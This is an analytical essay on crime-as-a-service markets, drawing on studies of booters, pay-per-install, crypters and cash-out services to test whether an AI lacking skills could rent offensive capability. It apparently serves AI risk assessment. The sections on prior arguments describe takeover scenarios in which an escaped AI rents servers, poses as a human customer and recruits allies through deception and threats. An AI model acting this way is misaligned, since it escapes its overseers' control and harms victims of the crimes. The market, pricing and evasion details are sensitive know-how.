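# Crime-as-a-service markets as evidence that offensive capability can be rented

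## What are crime-as-a-service markets, and why would they matter to an AI that lacks a skill?

Crime-as-a-service is the sale or rental of criminal tools, infrastructure or labour for use in other people's crimes. Its simplest product is the booter, a subscription website that floods an internet address chosen by the customer with traffic until the system there goes offline. This is a denial-of-service attack, or DDoS when the traffic comes from many machines at once. A teenager can subscribe for about 20 dollars a month, the going rate for unlimited use according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), a study of a global police operation against these sites. Often the subscriber needs only a web browser and an online payment tool, according to the US Department of Justice. He doesn't need to know how to hijack a computer, what kind of traffic overloads a server or how to find a hosting company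 that ignores complaints.

Police have dealt with cases roughly like this. In May 2015, a 17-year-old in Idaho faced possible charges for allegedly paying a third party to attack the West Ada school district, according to the blogger Dissent's *High schooler allegedly hired third party to DDoS his school district* (2015). Infosecurity Magazine's *DDoS-for-Hire* identified the third party as a DDoS-for-hire service. The district had 52 schools and 32,000 students. Kotaku's *Kid Arrested For Doxxing Entire School District* reported that its schools had no reliable internet access for over a week, during which pupils taking state tests lost their work. In November 2016, a subscriber to another DDoS-for-hire service, or "booter", attacked a school district near Pittsburgh and, according to the US Department of Justice, disrupted the systems of 17 other organisations. The man who ran that booter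 received a 13-month sentence in 2019. He had told one user that he did not care which addresses they attacked, according to Claims Journal's *Operator of ‘Booter’ Service for Cyber Attacks Sentenced to 13 Months* (2019).

### The four markets

Booters are a small part of a larger trade. Four markets are relevant to whether people can rent offensive capability, meaning the ability to harm, break into, coerce or defraud a target.

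One market sells attacks outright. It includes booters and the rental of botnets, which are sets of hijacked computers under common control. Another supplies ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Affiliates usually choose and attack the victims, then share the ransom with the software's developer. An affiliate who cannot break into a company's network may turn to an initial access broker, who sells access to networks that someone has already breached.

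A third market handles the cash-out, the step that turns a cryptocurrency ransom or the balance of a hijacked bank account into money the criminal can spend. Much of this work is done by money mules, people who lend their accounts or identities to receive criminal money and pass it on. The fourth market sells forged or stolen identity documents, mainly used to pass the identity check (often called "know your customer", or KYC) by which a bank or platform verifies that a new customer is a real, named person. A criminal who can carry out an attack may still be unable to collect, keep or spend the proceeds without mules or these documents.

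Together these tasks make up a value chain, the sequence of work a crime needs from making the tool to spending the money. Some of these tasks are more commoditized than others, meaning that one seller's version can more easily replace another's. Booters are highly commoditized. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) found plans at 10 to 300 dollars a month, with tiers based on the length and number of attacks. If a booter disappears, its customers can buy the same plan elsewhere. Money launderers are harder to replace, because a customer whose launderer disappears has probably lost the money too.

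### How the trade developed

In the early 2000s, people who stole card numbers or hijacked computers traded in internet chat channels and on web forums. The buyers in the channels were mostly criminals who had some skills and wanted to buy what they lacked. *Stress Testing the Booters* records that subscription booters, which catered to people without such skills, have existed since at least 2005. Anonymous marketplaces followed in the next decade. Silk Road, which ran from 2011 until the FBI closed it in 2013, dealt mainly in drugs, but it made public seller ratings and escrow familiar, and other criminal markets also used them. In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive.

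Ransomware groups then popularised the affiliate programme, in which the attacker pays for the software out of the proceeds. The supplier therefore benefits when customers succeed and has a reason to choose them carefully. More recently, much of the trade has moved to messaging apps. *Assessing the Aftermath* reports that some booters now accept attack commands typed into a chat channel, and that many booter operators were customers before they became sellers.

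### The argument in five premises

People built these markets for other people, but the markets also bear on AI safety testing. Testers commonly judge whether an AI system is dangerous by what it can do by itself, and they are reassured if it fails at some necessary task. That failure is less reassuring if the system can pay someone else to do the task. The question here concerns an AI system that buys a service on its own account, with no human behind it who wants the crime done. A fraudster who tells a software agent to shop for stolen cards is an ordinary criminal using a new tool, so that case falls outside the question.

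The argument that an AI buyer could rent what it lacks has five premises:

1. People buy attacks that they could not make.
2. What they buy works well enough.
3. What is for sale covers what an AI would lack.
4. An AI could meet the conditions of purchase.
5. Purchases can combine into an outcome that matters.

Each premise can be false even if the others are true. Many customers might pay for attacks that mostly fail. The attacks might work but not supply what the AI lacks. For example, an AI that writes good attack software gains little from a booter, though it may badly need a bank account. The right service might exist, but its seller might insist on a voice call, a deposit or an introduction from a known customer. And an AI might complete a hundred purchases that each cause a minor nuisance but don't combine into any larger harm.

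The full conclusion needs all five premises, so it is less likely to be true than any one of them. If each premise is 80 per cent likely given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is about 33 per cent (0.8 to the fifth power). The figure is only an illustration, and the premises are matters of degree. A service that works "well enough" for a pupil who wants a test postponed may not do so for a system that needs a server to stay up, paid for and unnoticed, for a year. Part of the argument would still hold if purchases failed to combine, because an AI that could buy one attack on a school district could still do to it what the subscriber near Pittsburgh did.

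Criminal markets give direct evidence only about whether people buy attacks they could not make themselves and whether those attacks work. They show what is for sale and on what terms. Whether the goods would suit an AI, and whether it could meet the terms, depends on facts about AI systems that police files on human customers do not contain.

### Who has argued that an AI could buy what it lacks

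The idea predates current AI systems. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, imagined an AI that gets from the internet to the physical world partly through ordinary commerce, such as rush courier delivery. He compared this to an intruder combining several weak flaws in a computer system to gain full control of it. The AI chains its capabilities, and if one path is blocked, it takes another. This is an early form of the premise about combining purchases. It assumes that a usable alternative exists at every step, which we can check against a real market.

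Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter. They are improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Some skills can produce others, so an AI strong in research might build itself the social skills it lacks. Economic productivity is on the list because it makes money to spend on the takeover, and money can in effect replace any ability that somebody else will sell. One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* said that an AI with plenty of funds and no more than human persuasiveness could probably get human AI researchers to help it, and that it could obtain the funds through business or hacking.

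Bostrom, however, counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A service on open sale cannot by itself give its buyer a superpower, because rivals and the police can buy it too. Renting might bring an AI up to the level of a competent criminal, but anything beyond that would have to come from scale, better planning, or skills that the AI did not buy.

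In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assumed AI systems that can do what a person working remotely from a computer can do, rather than superintelligent ones. He estimated that training the first such system takes about 10^30 computing operations, while running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run copies for a total of 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years of work. A population of that size has plenty of labour, but it still needs somewhere to run its servers where humans cannot switch them off.

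Karnofsky suggested that the AIs would recruit human allies to rent servers and acquire property for them. Because the property would officially belong to humans, the authorities might find the danger very hard to detect. In his notes he added that the AIs would not need allies for some purposes. Renting server time does not generally require anyone to appear in person, so an AI could pose as a customer. It could also sign an agreement digitally and pay from a bank account or in cryptocurrency, if humans were willing to deal with it. He thought even one escaped AI might grow this way while looking from outside like a group of people renting servers to run a trading strategy.

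He called the scenario speculative, and it differs from a criminal market in two ways. His AIs recruit allies through deception, threats and promises of good treatment after a takeover, and evidence about paid services doesn't show how well those methods would work. They also acquire land and computing power, which are legal goods with reputable sellers. An AI that turned to criminal sellers might face fewer questions about its identity, but it would lose the courts, refunds and seller reputations that make legal purchases fairly safe.

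Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, discusses the same difficulty in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He thinks the best counterargument to the fear that AI could overpower humanity is that AI systems have no bodies. He replies that they could take control of existing robots or build new ones, and that people already often act on behalf of others they have never met. Booter operators do this for their subscribers, and most employees of large companies do it for the owners. But those employees have a contract and a payroll department, and can go to court if they aren't paid.

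Businesses have begun to test this on a small scale. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) describes a legal marketplace where AI agents can post tasks, choose workers and pay them. By the platform's own count, more than 776,000 people had signed up. It is unclear whether many of the customers are AI agents. Gizmodo's *Rent-a-Human Site Lets AI Agents Hire an IRL Set of Opposable Thumbs* expresses doubt that agents acting autonomously had created the tasks on offer, which included holding up a sign to promote an AI company.

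### The case against buying

Critics can accept that these services exist and still doubt that an AI gains much from them, because every purchase ties the buyer to a person with their own interests. An AI that pays someone to break into a server faces a risk from that person as well as the risk from the server's owner, which it would face even if it broke in itself.

The seller can cheat the buyer. In criminal markets, a seller who takes payment and does not deliver is called a ripper, and an exit scam is when a market's operators shut it down and keep the money they owe its users. A cheated buyer cannot go to the police. The seller can also refuse the job, either at the outset or halfway through, when he has learned enough about the customer to ask for more money. Karnofsky's proviso about humans willing to make deals matters a good deal here, since a launderer who would work for a stranger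 might refuse a customer he suspected of being a machine. Or he might not care, as the operator in the Pittsburgh case did not care what his users attacked.

Finally, the seller can report the buyer or keep records that identify the buyer to police. In a takedown, police seize a service's websites, servers or staff, and they may also get its customer records. The Idaho pupil hired someone else to carry out the attack, but, as Kotaku observed, police still tracked him down. An AI can't be arrested, but a bank can freeze its accounts and a hosting company can switch off its servers. The people Karnofsky imagines renting property on its behalf can go to prison, which gives them a reason to tell police about it.

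In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one participant worried that an AI could come to own a large part of the world's wealth just by trading shares. Another answered that before that happened, governments would close the electronic exchanges and make share buyers appear in person and sign on paper. The reply overstates how readily governments close markets, but it is right that a rich AI would be vulnerable, because its money has value only as long as other people accept it.

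The same summary quotes a broader doubt from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who reviewed Bostrom's book. Davis denied that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power, and suggested that a supercomputer might be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse. One way an AI could turn intelligence into power is by earning money and hiring people. How much it would depend on those people is determined partly by how many of them a crime requires and which tasks the sellers leave to the buyer.

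## Which parts of a crime can be bought, and which must the buyer still do?

A gang that empties bank accounts needs a malicious program, a way to get it onto victims' computers, someone to operate it and someone to collect the money. The gang can handle each of these itself or pay an outsider. Companies make the same choice when they decide whether to build a part or buy it, and economists explain their decisions with transaction cost economics. In *Plug and Prey?*, van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) applied this theory to criminal markets and tested it on six years of data to find out which parts of a crime people actually buy.

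### Make or buy

The theory comes from the economist Oliver Williamson. Its main variable is asset specificity, or *k*, which measures how much of the work behind a product is useful only in one deal. A booter subscription has a *k* of zero, because one customer or one site can easily replace another. Neither side loses much if a sale goes wrong, so strangers can trade on an open market.

The value of *k* is higher when a gang orders a program to defeat one bank's login page. The programmer may spend a month on something no other customer wants, and the gang can then offer him half the agreed price. Or the gang may come to rely on him for repairs, and he can then raise his fee. Legitimate companies protect themselves with contract terms that courts enforce (the safeguards, or *s*, in Williamson's scheme), but criminals cannot go to court. Van Wegberg and colleagues therefore expected them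 to take such risky deals to small, invitation-only markets where the members know one another, or to do the work in-house, for example by learning the skill or bringing someone who has it into the gang.

The anonymous marketplaces that followed Silk Road suit only the simplest trades, because buyers make one-off purchases from sellers they cannot identify. If a part of a crime has become a standard good, it should be on sale there. Its absence would suggest that criminals still arrange it among themselves. The researchers could therefore count what was on sale to gauge which parts of a crime had become standard goods.

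### One crime in four steps

The researchers drew on earlier work to list eight ways of making money from cybercrime, including ransomware, advertising fraud and the resale of stolen card details. These share four main stages: development, distribution, takeover and cash-out. The researchers divided the stages into 13 components that a criminal might want to buy.

Banking malware goes through all four stages. For development, a gang can write its own program to steal login details or buy one. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015) reported that two of the best-known programs sold for roughly 1,000 to 10,000 dollars. Distribution puts the program on victims' computers. The gang can send infected emails or pay criminals who already control hijacked computers to install the program on them. The going rate per thousand computers was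 100 to 180 dollars in the United States or Britain and less than 10 dollars outside the United States and Europe, because criminals preferred richer victims.

In the takeover stage, the gang uses the infected computer to get into the victim's account. It may use a web inject, code that alters the bank's page in the victim's browser, for example by adding a request for extra details. It may also control the computer through a remote-access tool. In the cash-out stage, the gang moves the balance somewhere it can spend the money, usually with the help of money mules.

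At those prices, a gang could have put a ready-made program on 10,000 American computers for less than 12,000 dollars, but it would not yet have taken any money from anyone's account.

### What eight marketplaces sold

Van Wegberg and colleagues studied eight anonymous marketplaces that operated at various times between 2011 and 2017, from the original Silk Road to AlphaBay. They analysed about 44,000 listings and 564,000 transactions. Outsiders cannot see a marketplace's sales, so the researchers counted each piece of buyer feedback as one sale at the price listed that day. This gives a minimum estimate of sales, because some buyers leave no feedback and others leave a single comment on a bulk order.

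To sort the listings, the researchers labelled 1,500 by hand and trained a program on them. On average across categories, about 78 per cent of the listings the program put in a category belonged there. That is accurate enough to tell a large trade from a small one, but small differences between categories mean little.

| Component | Main goods on offer | Listings | Revenue (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
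| Cash-out | Card details, payment accounts, currency exchange | 12,125 | 7,864,318 |
| Websites | Web development, proxies, hijacked servers | 664 | 286,405 |
| Email | Address lists, spam services | 550 | 97,280 |
| Phone | Hacked mobile accounts, lists of numbers | 261 | 74,587 |
| Malware | Ransomware, assorted hacking tools | 310 | 57,598 |
| Botnets | Source code, ready-made set-ups, denial-of-service attacks | 125 | 46,904 |
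| Exploits | Code that uses flaws in office software and browsers | 115 | 17,603 |
| Remote-access tools | Programs for controlling a victim's computer | 105 | 16,070 |
| Apps | Malicious programs for Android phones | 144 | 12,815 |
| Hosting | Server space | 20 | 1,182 |
| Web injects | None found | 0 | 0 |
| JavaScript | None found | 0 | 0 |
| Customer service | None found | 0 | 0 |

Buyers spent at least 15 million dollars on cybercrime goods over six years. Nearly 7 million of this came from retail customers, who wanted a few stolen Netflix accounts or a fake identity card for their own use. The other 8 million or so paid for components of further crimes, and cash-out accounted for about 93 per cent of it. The remaining nine components on sale brought in about 610,000 dollars in total.

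The largest group of "cash-out" listings offered computer-generated card numbers that pass a simple check although no bank has issued them. Next came stolen cards with their owners' details, followed by guides to making money and recruitment of money mules. Some sellers did exchange bitcoin for cash, but much of what those buyers got was not really a cash-out service. A person who buys a stolen card number still has to turn it into money before the bank notices.

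Other categories had similar gaps. Phone fraud requires someone to persuade the victim, but sellers in the phone category supplied only the means of making calls. The exploits were mostly cheap and common, because people who find rare flaws in phones or browsers sell them privately or to specialist dealers. Tutorials were prominent among the botnet and cash-out listings, and their buyers still have to do the work themselves.

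Three components never appeared in either the random sample or a keyword search of all the listings: web injects, malicious JavaScript and customer service. Malicious JavaScript is code that criminals plant in web pages, for instance to make visitors' computers generate cryptocurrency. Customer service means helping victims pay. Many people whose files a ransomware gang has locked have never bought cryptocurrency, and the gang earns nothing from a victim who can't work out how to pay.

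Van Wegberg and colleagues suggest that such components are either hard to produce or useless after a single sale. This explanation makes sense for customer service, which may take days of conversation with each victim and close contact with whoever holds the decryption keys. It also makes sense for web injects, because the code has to match a particular bank's pages and be rewritten when those pages change. It fits JavaScript less well, since a script is easy to copy and resell.

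### The missing growth

The researchers were puzzled that the trade was so small. The FBI had estimated that ransomware took in more than a billion dollars in 2016, while sales of all components on these marketplaces came to about 2 million dollars that year, by the researchers' minimum count. Yet the parts of a ransomware business seemed to be available, including the malware, paid installation and cash-out. If newcomers could assemble such a profitable crime from bought parts, many would have tried, and trade in the parts should have grown much faster. Outside the cash-out category, monthly revenue rose only from about 5,000 dollars in 2013 to 15,000 in 2017. The researchers concluded that some critical part of the chain must still be hard to buy.

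This is plausible, but revenue is weak evidence for it. A copy of a malicious program is cheap and can be used in many attacks. The median price of a malware listing was about 5 dollars, so a thousand new ransomware criminals could have bought one each and added only about 5,000 dollars to the total. The number of sales is better evidence. Buyers left 2,446 pieces of feedback on malware listings in the whole period, compared with more than 236,000 on cash-out listings, which doesn't suggest a rush of newcomers. The billion-dollar figure may also be too high, since Thomas and colleagues warn that official and industry estimates of criminal revenue often rest on unknown methods.

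A bigger difficulty is that the newcomers may have been buying elsewhere. Van Wegberg and colleagues admit that subscriptions, affiliate programmes and services in languages other than English fit badly on anonymous marketplaces, and their data do not cover them. Booters show how much this can matter. British police said that one young man had made 385,000 dollars from his booter, about eight times what the whole botnet category earned on all eight marketplaces. And a would-be extortionist who joined a ransomware affiliate programme did not need to buy the software separately. The researchers also considered only criminals who want money, so a buyer with a political or other aim might need different parts.

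### Eleven years of one forum

Criminals also trade on web forums. In *Measuring Cybercrime as a Service (CaaS) Offerings in a Cybercrime Forum*, Akyazi, van Eeten and Gañán (2021) examined about 1.1 million opening posts from the market section of a large English-language hacking forum, dating from 2007 to 2018. (All three had also worked on *Plug and Prey?*, so the studies are not fully independent.) About 16 per cent of the posts offered or asked for a criminal service. That share stayed nearly steady, while the total number of posts fell after 2012, so this forum shows no sign that crime was turning into a service industry in those years.

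The researchers looked for 28 kinds of service that earlier work had described and found nine. Three of these accounted for more than 60 per cent of both supply and demand: botnets, web traffic (which included denial-of-service attacks) and fake popularity, such as paid followers and video views.

The count of nine services out of 28 probably understates the range. The researchers built their categories from 662 hand-labelled posts and dropped any service with fewer than five examples after a keyword search of 12,000 posts. They dropped money laundering, among others, for this reason. Yet a service with four posts among those 12,000 might have had more than 300 in the whole section. Several of the other services hardly existed as a trade, since the earlier work had listed them as only "emerging".

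On the forum, more than 70 per cent of posts about hiring a hacker came from people who wanted to hire one, whereas more than 70 per cent of posts about bulletproof hosting (server space from a company that ignores complaints) came from sellers. Skilled labour for a particular job was apparently scarcer than standard infrastructure, as transaction cost economics would predict.

For each kind of service, at least half of the sellers asked customers to continue by private message or on a chat app, so the public posts don't show how many deals followed or what the parties agreed. These sellers may have been tailoring their services to the customer, or hiding from moderators and police.

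### Suppliers who have suppliers

A buyer may not need to know about most of the supply chain, because his suppliers have suppliers of their own. Thomas and colleagues divide the underground economy into profit centres, where victims' money comes in, and support centres, which sell resources to other criminals. Their example is a spammer who advertises counterfeit handbags on Twitter.

A spammer who advertises handbags through many fake accounts has only to buy the accounts and post links, though a dozen parties may contribute to the scam. The merchant who sells him the accounts has already paid for internet connections that hide where the registrations come from, workers who solve the puzzles meant to keep out automated programs, and mobile numbers that receive verification codes. Other suppliers provide the web address and server behind his links. An affiliate programme takes the card payment,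 has the manufacturer deliver the handbag and gives the spammer a share.

The buyer still depends on people he has never dealt with. When Google began demanding a phone number, the price that account merchants' customers paid for a thousand fake accounts rose from roughly 30 dollars to as much as 500. Sellers of fake antivirus software took in more than 130 million dollars between 2008 and 2010 through affiliates who found the victims. In 2011, police, banks and security researchers froze the card payments and dismantled a botnet that spread the software. The affiliate programmes stopped, and even affiliates who were very good at finding victims had nothing to sell them.

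Thomas and colleagues list prices for many such resources but leave open whether criminals in general buy them. An advertisement shows only that someone hopes to sell something, so the feedback counts in *Plug and Prey?* are useful, despite their gaps, as evidence of purchases.

### Hiring people outside crime

Some of the missing suppliers may not be criminals. Paquet-Clouston, García and colleagues (2022), in *Entanglement*, studied three people who had helped to spread a banking trojan, a malicious program that poses as a useful one. The trojan infected nearly 800,000 Russian phones. The three ran websites that offered copies of Android apps altered to contain the trojan, and were paid for each installation.

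They also posted about 2,000 comments over 11 years on a public internet-marketing forum with more than 400,000 members. The most active of them wrote as a buyer in 62 per cent of his comments, looking for logos, texts, scripts and code reviews. They never hinted at crime in these comments, and a copywriter can write a website's text without knowing what its visitors will download.

The researchers searched 38 cybercrime forums for usernames from this forum to see how common such connections are. They found matches for 1,557 of 21,726 users, or 7.2 per cent. They regard this as a minimum because many people change their usernames, and the method missed all three known offenders. But the method can also mistake two people for one, and a comment on a crime forum is weak evidence of a crime, especially as half of the matched users had left three comments or fewer.

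Paquet-Clouston and colleagues cite a study of five Dutch police investigations into criminals who had sought out computing experts. In three of them, the criminals and the experts had a legal business relationship. This may help explain why crime forums have so few service listings, since web designers and translators can sell to criminals without advertising there.

If so, the shortage that puzzled van Wegberg and his colleagues is smaller than it looks. A gang can hire someone on the open labour market to build a website or translate a text. It is harder to hire someone there to write a web inject or run a help desk for ransom victims, because anyone who did that work would soon see what it was for.

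### Paying for upkeep

A criminal can keep using a logo he has paid for, but malware becomes less useful soon after it begins to circulate, because antivirus companies learn to recognise it. Criminals therefore pay for services, known as crypters, that disguise it. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (Jeannot, Marion and colleagues, 2026) analysed 491 threads about these services on a major Russian-language forum, from January 2020 to August 2025. *Plug and Prey?* left out this kind of site. Much of the material in the threads concerns subscriptions.

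Customers who buy a disguise for their malware are mainly paying for maintenance. Some sellers renew the disguise every 24 to 48 hours. Others guarantee it for three to seven days and replace it free if an antivirus product recognises it sooner. Subscriptions cost from 20 to 3,000 dollars a month, and automated services disguise a single file for as little as 5 dollars. The typical buyer runs a malware campaign, spends 500 to 3,000 dollars a month on disguises and may need a new one within hours of the old one being detected. Someone who paid only once would have working malware for perhaps a week.

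A shared disguise also loses value as more people use it, because once an antivirus company catches one customer's file, it may recognise the other customers' files. Exclusive versions cost much more, with some advertised at 8,000 to 12,000 dollars a month. Some gangs stop buying disguises and advertise for a full-time developer instead, at 5,000 to 15,000 dollars a month. They complain that the public services are slow, unstable or used by too many people. Williamson's theory would predict this, since a disguise that works because nobody else has it is no longer a standard good, and a gang that constantly needs one has reason to employ the person who makes it.

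These are asking prices and advertised claims. Jeannot and colleagues could not check how well the disguises worked or how many sellers found customers, and the advertised jobs may have gone unfilled. Suppliers can also do some of this work for the buyer. The makers of one malware tool rented to criminals have built a cheap disguising service into its settings, so their customers do not have to find one.

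### What the buyer still has to do

According to van Wegberg and colleagues, commoditization allows a criminal to replace specialised technical knowledge with "knowing what to buy". The buyer still needs to know a good deal, because he has to decide whom to attack and whether it would be worth the trouble. Akyazi and colleagues looked for 28 services, including target selection and value evaluation, but found neither of these two in the posts they labelled.

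The buyer must then make the purchases work together. To infect people through a web page, a criminal needs visitors, code that exploits a flaw in their browsers, and a program to install. Thomas and colleagues report that a server with the exploit code in place could once be rented for 50 dollars a day. That money was wasted if no visitors came, or if every antivirus product already recognised the program. The purchases also stay usable for different lengths of time. A program disguised to evade antivirus products may go undetected for a few days, while a stolen card works until the first suspicious purchase. If one supplier is late, another's delivery may no longer work when the buyer is ready to use it.

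The buyer also needs some idea of what things are worth, though the customers who most need to buy a product often know the least about it. Most services that solved website puzzles charged $1 or $2 per thousand, but others asked as much as $20 for the same work. Jeannot and colleagues found that people who need only one job from a crypter are especially likely to end up with a fraudulent seller, because they have no regular supplier to go back to.

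A buyer who gets help with every other task can still fail at the one that remains. Spam programmes give their affiliates the product, the shop and the payment system, so the affiliates need only bring in customers. A programme may sign up hundreds or thousands of affiliates, but Thomas and colleagues say that most of them may be completely ineffective. The programme can afford them because it pays only for sales. The three people who spread the banking trojan could buy almost anything a website needs, yet Paquet-Clouston and colleagues describe them as amateurs who struggled daily to make money from their sites.

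An AI buyer would have to do the same work. These markets would be most useful to an AI that could not write malware but could manage half a dozen suppliers for several weeks and notice when one had failed. They would be much less useful to an AI that wrote excellent malware but lost track of long projects.

Booters are the main exception, because their customers buy a finished attack. Van Wegberg and colleagues observe that most of these customers seem to be individuals who want to attack other individuals, and few are building a criminal business.

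## What does an unskilled buyer get from a rented attack?

Researchers have tested rented attacks by buying them and aiming them at their own servers and email accounts. The results bear on the argument's second premise, that what people buy works well enough, and vary a good deal between services. Booters are the easiest to test, because a researcher can order an attack on his own server and measure the traffic that arrives.

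### From a web form to a flood

A booter's customer chooses a type of attack from a menu and types in the victim's address. The website passes the order to an attack server, which the operators usually rent. In the most common kind of attack, this server sends small requests to badly configured machines on the internet and gives the victim's address as the sender, so the machines reply to the victim. According to *Stress Testing the Booters*, the replies were on average 26 to 603 times larger than the requests, depending on the type of machine. A modest server can therefore produce a large flood of traffic, which reaches the victim from many machines whose owners have nothing to do with the attack.

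For that study, the researchers examined the leaked databases of two booters, Asylum Stresser and Lizard Stresser. They also copied the activity log displayed on the site of a third booter, which they called VDO, every ten minutes for eight weeks.

| Booter | Period | Registered users | Paying subscribers | Revenue (dollars) | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum Stresser | October 2011 to March 2013 | 26,075 | 3,963 | 35,382 | 483,373 |
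| Lizard Stresser | December 2014 to January 2015 | 12,935 | 176 | 3,368 | 15,998 |
| VDO | December 2014 to February 2015 | 11,975 | 2,779 | 52,773 (estimate) | 138,010 |

Together, 6,918 subscribers paid about 91,500 dollars and launched some 637,000 attacks. The average subscriber spent 13 dollars on 92 attacks, or about 14 cents each. Booter operators have reasons to exaggerate, so the researchers checked one day of VDO's log against a dozen of the machines it was abusing. They found traces of attacks on all 44 victims the log listed for that type of attack. Asylum's customers seem to have thought the service was worth the money, since renewals brought in 45 per cent of its revenue.

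Many would-be customers found paying for an attack harder than launching it. Lizard Stresser accepted only bitcoin, and fewer than 2 per cent of its registered users ever subscribed, compared with 15 per cent at Asylum and 23 per cent at VDO, which both took PayPal. Lizard Stresser had also been in the news, however, so many people may have signed up out of curiosity. The researchers then reported the accounts of 23 booters to PayPal, which began to freeze them. The share of these booters that could take PayPal payments soon fell from 70 or 80 per cent to between 10 and 30 per cent, and seven of them closed. Most of the others turned to alternatives such as bitcoin, and *Assessing the Aftermath* reports that cryptocurrency has since replaced card payments in this market.

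### Promised and delivered power

The researchers also bought the cheapest one-month subscription from each of 15 booters, at prices from 2.50 to about 19 dollars. All 15 sent attack traffic to the test server. The researchers had chosen booters with good reviews, so a customer who picked one at random might do worse.

Kopp, Santanna and colleagues bought attacks from four popular booters in 2018 to find out whether the services deliver the power they advertise (*DDoS Hide & Seek*, 2019). They measured the traffic in gigabits per second (a fast home connection carries about one). One booter sold a basic plan for $19.83 that promised 8 to 12 gigabits per second, and a premium plan for $178.84 that promised 80 to 100.

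Ten attacks on basic plans from these booters averaged 1.4 gigabits per second, and the strongest reached about 7. The premium plan reached about 20 with one type of attack and 10 with another. A premium customer paid nine times as much for about three times the peak power, and got roughly a quarter of what the operators had promised. Both plans used the same badly configured machines, but the premium attack sent more traffic through them.

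These measurements could be too high or too low. Kopp and colleagues left out attacks that produced too little traffic to matter, so the average overstates the strength of the basic plans. But the strongest premium attack overwhelmed the researchers' connection and disrupted the measurement, so a larger connection might have recorded more traffic.

A flood of 1.4 gigabits per second can still block a household's internet connection or a small organisation's server. Most victims in the booters' records were home connections and game servers, but a few were government, police and journalists' sites. According to *Assessing the Aftermath*, typical attacks last 5 to 10 minutes, although customers can order several in a row, and are often too weak to shut down major sites. Many sites also route their traffic through companies that filter out malicious packets. A pupil can use such an attack to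 make a school's online exam fail, but is unlikely to take a large bank offline.

Some sellers offer attacks meant to get past these filters by sending requests that look like those of ordinary visitors. The security company Kaspersky analysed more than 256,000 darknet posts and found such attacks in 92 per cent of offers, according to Gadgets Magazine's *DARKNET DDOS ATTACKS CAN COST AS LITTLE AS USD30, KASPERSKY FINDS* (2026). It identified 148 sellers, with subscriptions starting at one dollar. A subscription costs the same whoever the victim is. Customers can also pay a broker 30 to 2,000 dollars to arrange a particular attack. Gibson (2026) explains in *The ever-lower cost of launching a DDoS attack* that brokers price each job separately, partly by its target and duration, so a harder target may cost more. These are advertised prices, and it is not clear from the posts whether the attacks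 get past the filters.

### A thousand hijacked computers

Criminals run pay-per-install services, which install other people's malware for a fee. The services often buy access to computers from affiliates, who choose how to infect them. In *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, Caballero, Grier and colleagues (2011) infiltrated four of these services over six months. Their programs imitated the software a service leaves on a hijacked computer, and so received the files that customers had paid to distribute. They collected more than a million downloads through connections in 15 countries.

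Customers paid 100 to 180 dollars for a thousand American or British computers, 20 to 160 dollars for a thousand elsewhere in Europe, and 7 or 8 dollars for a thousand in the cheapest regions, mostly in Asia. Prices differed partly because customers used the computers for different things. A program that sends spam needs little more than an internet address, and the researchers found one such program spread evenly around the world. Sellers of fake antivirus software concentrated on Europe and the United States because they need victims who can read the warning and have a convenient way to pay.

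Customers paid once for each computer but had to share it, because the services installed several customers' programs on the same computer and an affiliate might sell it to more than one service. In one experiment, the researchers ran one piece of a service's software in a controlled environment. Within ten minutes, this led to at least ten other programs being installed, including spam senders, password stealers and a rival service's software. Each new program makes the owner more likely to notice a problem and clean the computer, in which case every earlier customer loses it.

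Customers usually had to disguise their programs from antivirus products themselves. About 8 per cent of the files that Caballero and colleagues collected in August 2010 did nothing they could detect, and the 243 they examined by hand appeared to be corrupted. Some customers may therefore have paid to distribute a program that could not run. The researchers did not buy any installations, so they could not count how many working computers a customer received for each thousand ordered. But they found that these services distributed 12 of the 20 most widespread malware families, which suggests that criminals who made money from infected computers thought the installations were worth buying.

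The trade also has an openly commercial version, which mostly installs unwanted advertising software and dubious "clean-up" tools. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* (2016) found prices of 10 cents to 1.50 dollars per installation, or 100 to 1,500 dollars per thousand. These higher prices don't mean that hijacked computers had become more expensive, because these networks sold a different product and presented themselves as ordinary businesses.

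### Renting a household's address

Botnet owners now also rent out their victims' internet connections as residential proxies. A residential proxy relays a customer's traffic through a device in someone's home, so a website visit appears to come from an ordinary household. Some proxy companies recruit device owners openly, but others use hijacked devices.

The operators of Kimwolf, a botnet of more than 2 million Android devices, sold denial-of-service attacks, app installations on the infected devices, and proxy bandwidth. Many of the devices were cheap television boxes, and most of the infections were in Vietnam, Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia. The security company Synthient reported that the bandwidth cost as little as 0.2 cents per gigabyte, or $1,400 a month for unlimited use, according to The Hacker News' *Kimwolf Android Botnet Infects Over 2 Million Devices via Exposed ADB* (2026).

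Kimwolf's operators seem to have sold much of this capacity wholesale. In October 2025 the botnet grew to 800,000 devices, and The Hacker News' *Researchers Null-Route Over 550 Kimwolf and Aisuru Botnet Command Servers* (2026) reports that nearly all the new ones were on offer at a single proxy service. Krebs on Security's *Who Benefited from the Aisuru and Kimwolf Botnets?* (2026) reports that sellers of access to the devices met on a chat server that had fewer than 150 members when the journalist Brian Krebs joined. International police moved against the botnet in late March 2026, according to CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026).

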